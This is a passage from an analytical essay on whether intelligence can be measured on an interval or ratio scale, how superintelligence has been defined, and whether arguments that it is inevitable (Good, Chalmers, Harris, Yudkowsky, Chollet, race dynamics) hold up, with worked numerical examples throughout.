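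Saying that one model is more intelligent than another requires only a ranking. Saying that AI is improving faster than it used to requires a scale with equal steps, because it compares the sizes of two improvements. Saying that one model is twice as intelligent as another, or that intelligence grows by a fixed percentage every year, also requires the scale to have a true zero.

In this invented example, five models come out a year apart, and each column shows their progress in a different way. The time horizon works like METR's, and the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. The index adds 10 points whenever the horizon doubles.

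| Year | Index | Time horizon | One-hour tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 3 | 30 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 4 | 40 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 5 | 50 | 16 hours | 94% |

Progress is steady in the index, accelerates in hours and slows down in the last column. But all three columns rank the models in the same order, and anyone can calculate each column from the others. We can say definitely whether the horizon in hours is accelerating, but we can't say this about intelligence unless somebody shows that equal increases in one of these columns represent equal increases in intelligence.

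Hours seem a poor unit of intelligence. METR's measured time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If intelligence were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more intelligence than the entire earlier history of computing. Employers might still prefer hours, because they pay wages by the hour. Epoch AI's index shows less dramatic progress, but its equal steps come from the curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and benchmark scores.

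According to the same essay, the psychologist Joel Michell argued in 1997 that whether an attribute comes in amounts is itself a scientific question, and that psychologists skipped it when they began assigning numbers. This doesn't prove that intelligence is *not* a quantity. The size of an equal step also varied slightly between early thermometers that used different liquids, until thermodynamics gave physicists a temperature scale that didn't depend on any liquid. Intelligence has no theory like that yet, though it might one day.

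### The logarithm and the school grades

Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". With R for resources, this means:

intelligence = log R

Every tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $1 million to $10 million adds as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion.

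If the equation is a definition, it can't be wrong, but it absurdly implies that a developer who wasted nine-tenths of the computing budget would have a more intelligent model than one who spent a fifth as much and wasted nothing. If it is a discovery, somebody must have measured intelligence separately, on a scale with equal steps. Altman appeals to scaling laws, which hold over a very wide range of resources. But these laws mostly describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as resources grow, and nobody knows how to convert a reduction in errors into an amount of intelligence.

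Another of his observations is that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. This also seems to require equal steps. However, combining the two observations makes the intelligence scale disappear. If value were merely exponential in intelligence, then, using natural logarithms:

value = e^(k × log R) = R^k

Growth faster than exponential therefore means that value eventually outpaces every fixed power of the resources, whatever k is. Economic data on money spent and value gained could support or refute this claim without anyone measuring intelligence. Altman's argument for continued investment depends on this claim, so the lack of a proper intelligence scale doesn't refute his argument.

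In *Situational Awareness*, which Notes from the Circus quotes, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He thought that extending straight trend lines was enough to predict AGI by 2027.

The comparison correctly shows that each model was better than the last. But school grades are equal steps in time, not in ability, so a straight line through them doesn't give a rate of improvement that can be extended to future models. Children also gain abilities in a typical order that models don't follow. A preschooler can remember a new friend's name a week later, which GPT-4 couldn't do. Like IQ, the scale also has an upper limit, since there is no grade above the best professor to assign to a machine.

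### Definitions without a number

A workable definition of "superintelligence" matters because executives have started to use the word for the AI they already sell. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (2026) describes how Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk switched to the term on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls.

The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Bostrom's best-known definition is slightly weaker because it requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

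Bostrom calls his definition vague and divides superintelligence into three forms. The easiest to measure is speed superintelligence, a system that can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Speed has a true zero and equal units, so "10,000 times faster" has a clear meaning even when "10,000 times more intelligent" doesn't.

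Thinking faster has limited benefits. A sped-up copy of a mediocre mathematician might just produce mediocre proofs faster. Physical processes would also still take as long as they do now, so a four-month crop trial would feel to such a mind like more than 3,000 years.

Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. It must do more than outperform any individual, because organisations already do that when they build a space shuttle. Bostrom's example is an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein is born for every 10 billion people, about 700,000 would be alive there at once. The threshold is relative to the early twenty-first century, and Bostrom notes that present-day humanity might nearly qualify by the standards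 of the Pleistocene, when the population was at least a thousand times smaller.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom says its thinking should be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Some large animals probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, and ants live in large, well-organised societies. He therefore argues that speed and numbers can't fully explain our lead over other animals, and that the rest must come from how human brains work.

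The comparison with animals makes quality superintelligence easier to imagine but no easier to test. Bostrom acknowledges that we have no experience of minds above the top of the human range. He also says he judges animals by complex tasks that matter to humans. That standard is reasonable for judging what a machine could do to us or for us, but it is not a neutral measure of minds.

To describe what a superintelligence could accomplish, Bostrom drops general measures and lists six kinds of task: improving intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work. A system that excels sufficiently at one of them has what he calls a superpower, and a full superintelligence has all six. The list is far more useful than an IQ of 6,455, because someone can test each item separately and tell from a high result what the system could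 do. Bostrom doesn't try to combine the items into a single measure.

In 2025 Altman suggested that ChatGPT was already, "in some big sense", more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. This is a point about reach rather than intelligence, since a mediocre adviser with 500 million clients would also have enormous influence.

In a debate about scaling up models such as GPT-3, the psychologist Steven Pinker strongly denied that superintelligence is a coherent concept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it was, with the qualification that he couldn't give necessary and sufficient conditions for it. He could still name things an AI might do that would lead him to call it superintelligent. Aaronson's position seems right, since we use many words, such as "genius", without an exact threshold, but it leaves borderline cases hard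 to judge.

### Better at 95 tasks out of 100

An AI system might be better than every human at 95 of 100 intellectual tasks and worse than people at the other five. Good's definition excludes this system because he wrote "all". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) requires a superintelligent machine to have intelligence in every intellectual domain, which would exclude the system if it had no ability in one of the five. Bostrom's "virtually all" would probably include it if its lead on the 95 is large.

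One might try to settle the case with an average. Give the best human at each task a score of 100, and let the system score 120 on the 95 tasks and 20 on the five. If the five tasks together carry a share w of the total weight, then:

average = 120 × (1 − w) + 20 × w = 120 − 100w

With equal weights, w is 0.05 and the system scores 115, well ahead of the humans. At w = 0.2 it ties with them, and at w = 0.3 it scores 90 and loses. So anyone who thinks each of the five tasks matters about five times as much as each of the others can conclude that humans are still ahead. The calculation also assumes that a 20-point lead means the same in chess as in translation, which is another choice.

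Even the count of 95 depends on how the tester divides the tasks. If the tester splits each of the five weak tasks into 20 smaller ones, the same system wins only 95 of 195. If the tester instead merges 90 of the system's 95 strong tasks into 10 broad ones, it wins 15 of 20.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) generalise this point. They imagine somebody listing all types of cognitive task, weighting them, and perhaps adding a rule that incompetence at an important task lowers the total. The result might be an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about equally plausible scoring method that gave a very different number. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. On their view, neither a silly error nor an excellent IQ score shows whether a system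 has outstanding general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out a precise score but still allows many comparisons. A system that beat every human at all 100 tasks would rank higher under any positive weights. They also accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure. Real disputes arise only where reasonable weights produce different rankings, as they do for the 95-task system.

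The meaning also depends on which humans the system has to beat. Suppose a second system ranks second in the world at each of the 100 tasks, with a different person first each time. It would beat any individual at 99 or all 100 of them, so it would be a more capable all-rounder than any person. "More intelligent than any human" is true of this system if we compare it with people one at a time, but false if it has to beat the best specialist at each task.

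Whether the first system counts as superintelligent therefore depends mostly on which five tasks it fails and why we are asking. If it can't identify smells or judge a poem, I expect most people would still call it superintelligent. If it can't remember what it learned yesterday or notice its own mistakes, those failures will spoil much of its work on the other 95 tasks whenever a job takes several days. Somebody worried about a takeover would look first at hacking, persuasion and planning, and would not be much reassured by five failures elsewhere. An employer hoping to replace an entire workforce would care much more about those failures.

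### General, specialised or universal

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" has no single meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. He also argued that human minds are not general-purpose.

The first half of his objection is strong against anyone who places mice, people and machines on a single line and extends it upwards, but it doesn't show that machines can't surpass us. Because size has three dimensions, there is often no single answer to which of two boxes is bigger, but a box that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger by any standard. A machine could likewise surpass people on every dimension that anyone cares about.

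In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that "artificial general intelligence" is therefore a misnomer. He preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". In December 2025 he went further and dismissed the idea of general intelligence altogether. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

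Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he argued that brains and large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards both as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory.

LeCun and his co-authors disagreed in a paper that The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reported on in March 2026. They replied that even under ideal conditions, the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that our intelligence feels general to us because we can't perceive what we are missing.

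A calculation supports the fraction. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer to every possible list of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, about 10³⁰, and each can get either answer, so there are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ different rules. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits could represent at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ of them, which is practically none. The same is true of a data centre with a billion times more memory. The calculation shows that no finite mind is universal, which Hassabis had already accepted. But nearly all these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody will ever need, so it is little evidence of how well people handle problems that do arise.

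Hassabis's argument has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on "enough time". A person with pen and paper can in principle carry out every step of a chess program. If the program examines 10 million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, the person would need 19 years without sleep to reproduce one second of the program's play. An ordinary laptop is also close to a Turing machine, but it doesn't learn chess just because it could run a program that does. Being able to carry out a method is different from being able to find it. If general intelligence means only what a system could compute with unlimited time, then people, laptops and superintelligences all have it, and they differ in how quickly and reliably they find good methods.

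Both men are therefore partly right. People find seeing, talking and handling objects easy and multiplying long numbers hard, so the pattern of human ability is peculiar to our species. People have also learned to do quantum physics and write operas, which our ancestors didn't need to survive. Johnson quotes Chen making a distinction similar to Hassabis's. Chen says that no human can do everything and that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

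The dispute matters less for superintelligence than its intensity suggests. If humans are specialists, a machine only has to beat us in a small part of the range of possible tasks, which sounds easier. LeCun's side seems to agree, since the paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal. LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about how far current systems have come. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (May 2026), LeCun suggests that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, while Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years.

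### What "no free lunch" rules out

Critics of generality often appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. The theorems show, roughly, that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training data.

A game with four cards shows why. Each card has a 0 or a 1 on its hidden side, and a player turns over three and guesses the fourth. One player always guesses the digit that has come up more often, and another always guesses the other digit. There are 16 possible arrangements of the cards. Whatever the first three show, the fourth is 0 in one arrangement and 1 in another, so each player is right in exactly 8 of the 16. Guessing the more frequent digit therefore has no advantage, even though it looks sensible, and no cleverer method would have one either.

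The tie depends on giving all 16 arrangements the same weight. Suppose instead that all four cards match half of the time, with all 0s and all 1s equally likely, and that the other 14 arrangements share the remaining half equally. The player who follows the majority is then right about 71 per cent of the time, and the other player about 29 per cent. Learning works here because the deck has a pattern and following the majority suits it.

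The theorems rule out a learner that is better than all others without any assumptions about the problems it will face. Nothing could therefore meet a definition of superintelligence that required superiority on every logically possible problem. Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent dominates another in all computable environments has a similar consequence.

But the real world is much more like the second deck. Objects stay where people leave them, and a medicine that worked on the last thousand patients will probably work on the next. A machine could surpass people at every task they care about by exploiting such regularities better than they do, without violating any theorem. The theorems also can't show that humans are especially narrow, because a child, a chess champion and a superintelligence would all do exactly as well as a tossed coin when averaged over all 16 arrangements of the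 first deck.

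## The arguments that superhuman general intelligence is inevitable

No theorem rules out a machine that surpasses people at every task they care about. Some writers call such a machine inevitable, but "inevitable" can mean four different things: that the machine is possible, that somebody will probably build it, that it will be built soon, or that it will be built whatever people choose.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, the 2032 Olympic Games will very probably take place, but only because many people want them to, and the organisers could still cancel them. Similarly, a superintelligence could be very likely because AI companies are determined to build it, even though they could stop.

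### Good's last invention

Good (1965) made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than they can. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave people far behind.

Good (1962) had already sketched a version of the argument that starts with a much less intelligent machine. He thought that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach this last machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

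Good's definition implies that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself. If people designed the first one, it is no better than the best machine people can design, and a machine that surpasses people at design could make a better one. But the definition compares machines only with people, so it doesn't guarantee that the second machine would be a better designer than the first, or that each improvement would be as large as the last.

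Good assumed that the first machine was possible. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but he gave no proof, and the century ended without such a machine. He didn't claim that it would come regardless of what people chose. He opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, which suggests he thought people could affect the date.

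### From AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
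3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

Chalmers says that each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a lack of interest and a successful ban. If people turned out to be incapable of building AI, that would make the first premise false rather than count as a defeater.

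Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. This is strong evidence that human-level AI is possible but weaker evidence about when it will arrive, because evolution may have needed a great deal of luck or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce.

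Chalmers's second premise depends on how people first build AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can make babies more intelligent just by getting better at reproducing. A perfect emulation of a brain would be similarly hard to improve. Programs and training methods, by contrast, usually leave room for improvement. Today's language models come from training, which supports his premise, but the premise applies only once a machine has reached the human level.

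The third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most important assumption and thinks there is a reasonable initial case for it, but no conclusive argument.

If the premises hold, AI++ is likely within centuries unless something prevents it. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His argument allows that people could choose to prevent AI++, and he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, such as disinclination or deliberate prevention. The philosopher Prinz (2013) therefore calls AI++ "likely, but not quite inevitable". Someone certain of all three premises who gave a permanent ban an even chance of success should put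 the probability of AI++ at no more than 50 per cent.

### Harris's two doors

In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris comes much closer to saying that people have no choice. He challenges anyone who doubts that superintelligence is inevitable to reject one of three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will continue to improve their machines, and humans are probably nowhere near the peak of intelligence.

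Harris says the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress will eventually lead to superhuman general intelligence, but a machine could improve forever without reaching even the human level. Suppose the human level is 100 on some scale and a machine starts at 50. If it gains 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and so on, it improves every year but never passes 90. Someone could therefore accept all three of Harris's assumptions and still deny his conclusion. He also needs to assume that the gains will stay large enough and will occur in the abilities where machines are behind.

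The assumption that people will keep improving intelligent machines rests on there being only two possibilities. Either progress stops permanently, which Harris thinks would take something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid, or it continues until machines are smarter than we are. But people could also keep improving some machines and decide against building others. A society could develop better medical scanners and translation software for centuries without ever making a system that can do everything.

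Harris says "there's no brake to pull", yet he recommends something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race. He doesn't think such a project could prevent superintelligence, but if it prevented a race, people would have at least some control over when superintelligence arrives.

He doesn't claim that superintelligence will arrive soon. He thinks even 50 years would be little time to prepare, so a distant date is no reason to relax. That is a fair point, and it doesn't depend on his claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

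### Room above the human level

Harris's remaining assumption, that people are far from the peak, is the strongest part of his case. As Chalmers says, it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit. The birth canal also limits the size of a human brain at birth, a constraint that doesn't apply to data centres.

Harris adds that a machine could surpass us through speed alone. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The multiplication is about right, but it assumes that the machine and the brain need the same number of steps to produce the same idea. If the machine needed a thousand times as many, it would be only 1,000 times faster and would do about 20 years of work in a week.

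The distance to the limit also varies by task. A careful adult can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence. The best human chess players were far from the limit, and computers now play much better than they do. Nobody knows how much better than humans a system could become at persuading a stubborn person or predicting an election ten years ahead. The assumption is therefore very plausible for some abilities and uncertain for others.

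In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so differences between people don't show what a very different mind could do. He noted that people have walked on the Moon, while even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket.

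Yudkowsky is right that the range of human ability sets no upper limit for machines. Chollet's observation still counts against the weaker idea that a high IQ score translates directly into power. A brilliant person can't do much without money, colleagues or equipment, and a machine might also need time to acquire them.

### Gains that shrink

Chollet's more important objection is that self-improvement is already common and doesn't usually lead to explosive growth. Better robots help manufacture better robots, and science produces instruments that help scientists. But some other part of the system then becomes a bottleneck, and Chollet thinks the resulting progress is roughly linear. As evidence, he says physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

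Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor. But it doesn't show that intelligence would grow quickly, since an economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of science in recent decades, but he blames human institutions. He also notes that every new scientist has to learn the subject from scratch, while a machine could copy what an earlier one knew. Copying is an advantage, but it wouldn't help if the remaining discoveries were much harder to make.

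Whether successive improvements lead to AI++ depends on the size of each gain, as a calculation with Chalmers's figures shows. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the 49th improvement brings capability to more than 100 times the starting level. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, capability never exceeds the starting level by more than about 21 per cent. In this second case, a sequence that began with the best human researcher would still produce a superhuman machine, but not AI++.

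Yudkowsky argues that machines can overtake a long human effort very quickly, as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. People had been accumulating knowledge of Go for centuries, but the program became far better than any person after three days of playing against itself. He sees no strong reason why a machine couldn't do the same for reasoning or science. One possible reason is that most scientific questions can't be simulated or scored as Go can, where a program can play millions of games inside a computer and get a definite result from each one.

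### Waiting for the experiment

Physical experiments slow down even a very fast thinker. Suppose a project takes researchers 12 months, with 10 spent thinking and 2 spent waiting for results. If they thought 1,000 times faster, the thinking would take about seven hours, but the waiting would still take two months. The whole project would go only about six times faster.

Yudkowsky allows for some of this. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who can't do new physical experiments, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. In a simple model like the one above, a 50-fold speed-up requires that waiting take up less than 2 per cent of the original research time. That could be true, since fast researchers would choose smaller experiments with quicker results, but it is far from obvious in a field where a large training run can last months.

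The same problem affects the "speed explosion", which Chalmers describes separately from the explosion of intelligence. If machines design hardware that is twice as fast every two years of their subjective time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical laws prevent this, but a practical limit would appear much sooner. If building each new generation of chips takes at least six months, four years allow at most eight generations.

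Bottlenecks and shrinking gains are therefore good reasons to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive soon or that an intelligence explosion would be unlimited. They don't show that superhuman AI is impossible or even unlikely, because slow progress could also produce it.

### A proof that learning cannot get there

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much stronger objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claimed to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish. They concluded that, if so, any AI system people create in the short run is at best a "decoy".

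The proof concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves suitably a little more often than chance:

probability of suitable behaviour ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that suit situation s, and ε is a small margin. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours suit the situation, random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to succeed slightly more often. This sounds like a very low bar for human-like intelligence.

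Van Rooij and colleagues then argue that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve a task already known to be intractable. In that task, somebody gets a source of data with a guarantee that either a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and has to say which. Applying the fast method to the data and checking whether the resulting program beat chance would give the answer. They conclude that no fast method for Dr Ingenia's task exists.

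*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in the proof. The proof requires a method that works on data from practically any source, but Dr Ingenia needs one that works only on human behaviour. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write recognisable sentences. A method could exploit this structure and still fail on data from a source designed to be unpredictable, such as a cryptographic code.

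Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, is intractable, yet computers learned to do this in 2012. It would even imply the same about learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof or its definition of the task must therefore be flawed.

Anyone repairing the proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this kind of data is hard to learn from. They would also have to account for the built-in biases of learning methods, some of which suit a particular kind of data. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a presentation by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". AI developers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

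Guerzhoy's criticism seems to invalidate the proof as it stands, but he doesn't claim that learning human-level intelligence is feasible. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Even a correct proof about learning from human examples wouldn't rule out other routes to AGI. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and evolution produced human intelligence without examples of human behaviour.

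### AI systems that do AI research

Good and Chalmers had to argue about self-improvement in the abstract, but there is now some direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is also not an independent measurement, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

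Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is less surprising given that if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the total time would fall to 74 per cent of the original and the pace would rise by about 35 per cent. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with work it doesn't lead, but it also generously assumes that the work Claude leads takes no time.

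Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, found that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. To use Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear weapon, a chain reaction continues only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Similarly, AI research would sustain itself only if each unit of progress made at least one more possible without extra human effort.

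A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress greatly. If each unit of progress led to 0.6 of another, the total would be 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5 units for every one that people contributed. At 0.9, the total would be 10 units. The findings count against the claim that an intelligence explosion has begun, but they don't show that the loop will stay weak.

### Forecasts

Chalmers lists several early predictions whose dates have passed or soon will. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In surveys by Müller and Bostrom (2016) and by Grace and colleagues (2018), most machine learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence was more likely than not by 2050 or 2060.

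The newer forecasts still vary widely. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expected year is 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, as it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

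In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without any human involvement by the end of 2028. He knows the technology well but also has a stake in it. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

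The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. An AI system could outperform most professionals without setting off an intelligence explosion, and according to the philosopher Thorstad, only "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. The forecasts also aren't evidence that people couldn't stop AI. Forecasters who think a ban might work already account for that in their probabilities, so even a forecast of 95 per cent might mean only that a ban is unlikely.

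### Competition between companies and states

People who think nobody will stop developing AI usually point to competition. Harris argues that companies and governments will see themselves as being in a race whose winner wins the world. If a machine thinks a million times faster than people, a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of human thinking. He concludes that whatever is easiest to build will come first, whether or not it is safe.

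Chalmers heard a similar argument when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

The table shows why the argument is persuasive. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to state A, where higher is better. In the last column, building superintelligence carries a 50 per cent chance of a disaster worth zero to everybody.

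| Who builds | Value to A without risk | Value to A with a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | 4 | 2 |
| Only B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both states | 2 | 1 |

Without risk, A does better by building, whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both build, although both would have preferred that neither did. With a 50 per cent risk, A should build only if it expects B to build. At that level of risk, neither state would have a reason to start if each could trust the other to hold back.

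With these numbers, a state has no incentive to race against a rival that holds back once the risk exceeds 25 per cent. Competition alone therefore doesn't make superintelligence inevitable. The result depends on how dangerous each side thinks the technology is and whether it can check what the other is doing. A state that puts the risk at 5 per cent would still race, and it could push a more worried rival into racing too.

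Katja Grace, who led the 2018 survey, disputes the assumption that people always build a technology that offers an advantage. Her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists technologies that people have slowed down or avoided, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering and nuclear power. Biologists in the 1970s agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, although the bacteria kill about half a million people a year. Grace also argues that a race to build something that would kill the winner isn't really an arms race, because nobody gains by winning it.

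These examples refute the general rule that valuable technology always gets built as fast as possible. Genetic modification of people is an especially strong example, because it might make a country more competitive, yet countries have largely avoided it without a treaty among all of them. But several of the other cases are only delays. Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA under new rules, and countries still build nuclear power stations. Few of the technologies on her list promised a quick military advantage or anything like the profits that AI companies expect.

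Grace's examples show that restraint is possible, not that it is likely for AI. Developers can stop for a short time, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August 2026, but a permanent halt would have to last through changes of government and the arrival of cheaper computers. Chalmers also doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. The competition argument supports the claim that superintelligence is hard for any single company or country to prevent. It does not support the much stronger claim that superintelligence will arrive whatever people choose, because a race consists of people's choices.

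### The arguments without a single scale

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher writing for IEET, a technology ethics institute, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, but he assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value. He admits that his argument depends on this measure. If the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, because steady percentage gains on the first become shrinking percentage gains on the second.

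One response is that "intelligence" is only shorthand. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares it with "strength", a useful word even though nobody can say whether Mike Tyson is objectively stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. "Strength" would become useless if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights. This is a sensible defence of the word, but it makes the argument for superintelligence depend on abilities continuing to correlate as machines improve.

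Chalmers gives a better answer by restating the argument without the concept of intelligence. This version requires an ability, G, such that a system with more of it can build a successor that has proportionately more again. People must also be able to build a system that exceeds them in G. And a large enough increase in G must increase some other ability, H, that we care about. For instance, G could be skill at AI research and H skill at developing medicines.

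Good's argument hardly needs changing. His definition mentions all intellectual activities, but only the design of machines drives the explosion. Harris relies much more on a single scale, since he places a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann along one "spectrum of intelligence" and extends it upwards. The premises can be restated as follows:

| With one scale | With specific abilities | What would count against it |
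|---|---|---|
| Machines will become more intelligent than people | AI systems will do AI research better than the best researchers | The systems keep needing people to choose good questions and catch bad results |
| More intelligent machines will build even more intelligent ones | Each system will build a successor that is better at AI research by at least the same proportion | The gains shrink with each generation |
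| People are far from the peak of intelligence | People are far from the best possible performance at the tasks in question | The best people already do about as well as a task allows |
| The result will be superintelligence | Better AI researchers will build systems that are better at science, strategy and other tasks | AI research improves while the other abilities stall |

The restated argument still needs a measure with a true zero for the ability that drives the explosion, because "proportionately more" has no meaning on a scale that only ranks systems. One natural candidate in AI research is the amount of computing power a system's successor needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If each generation halved that amount in no more time than the previous generation took, researchers would have evidence of self-amplification without any score for general intelligence.

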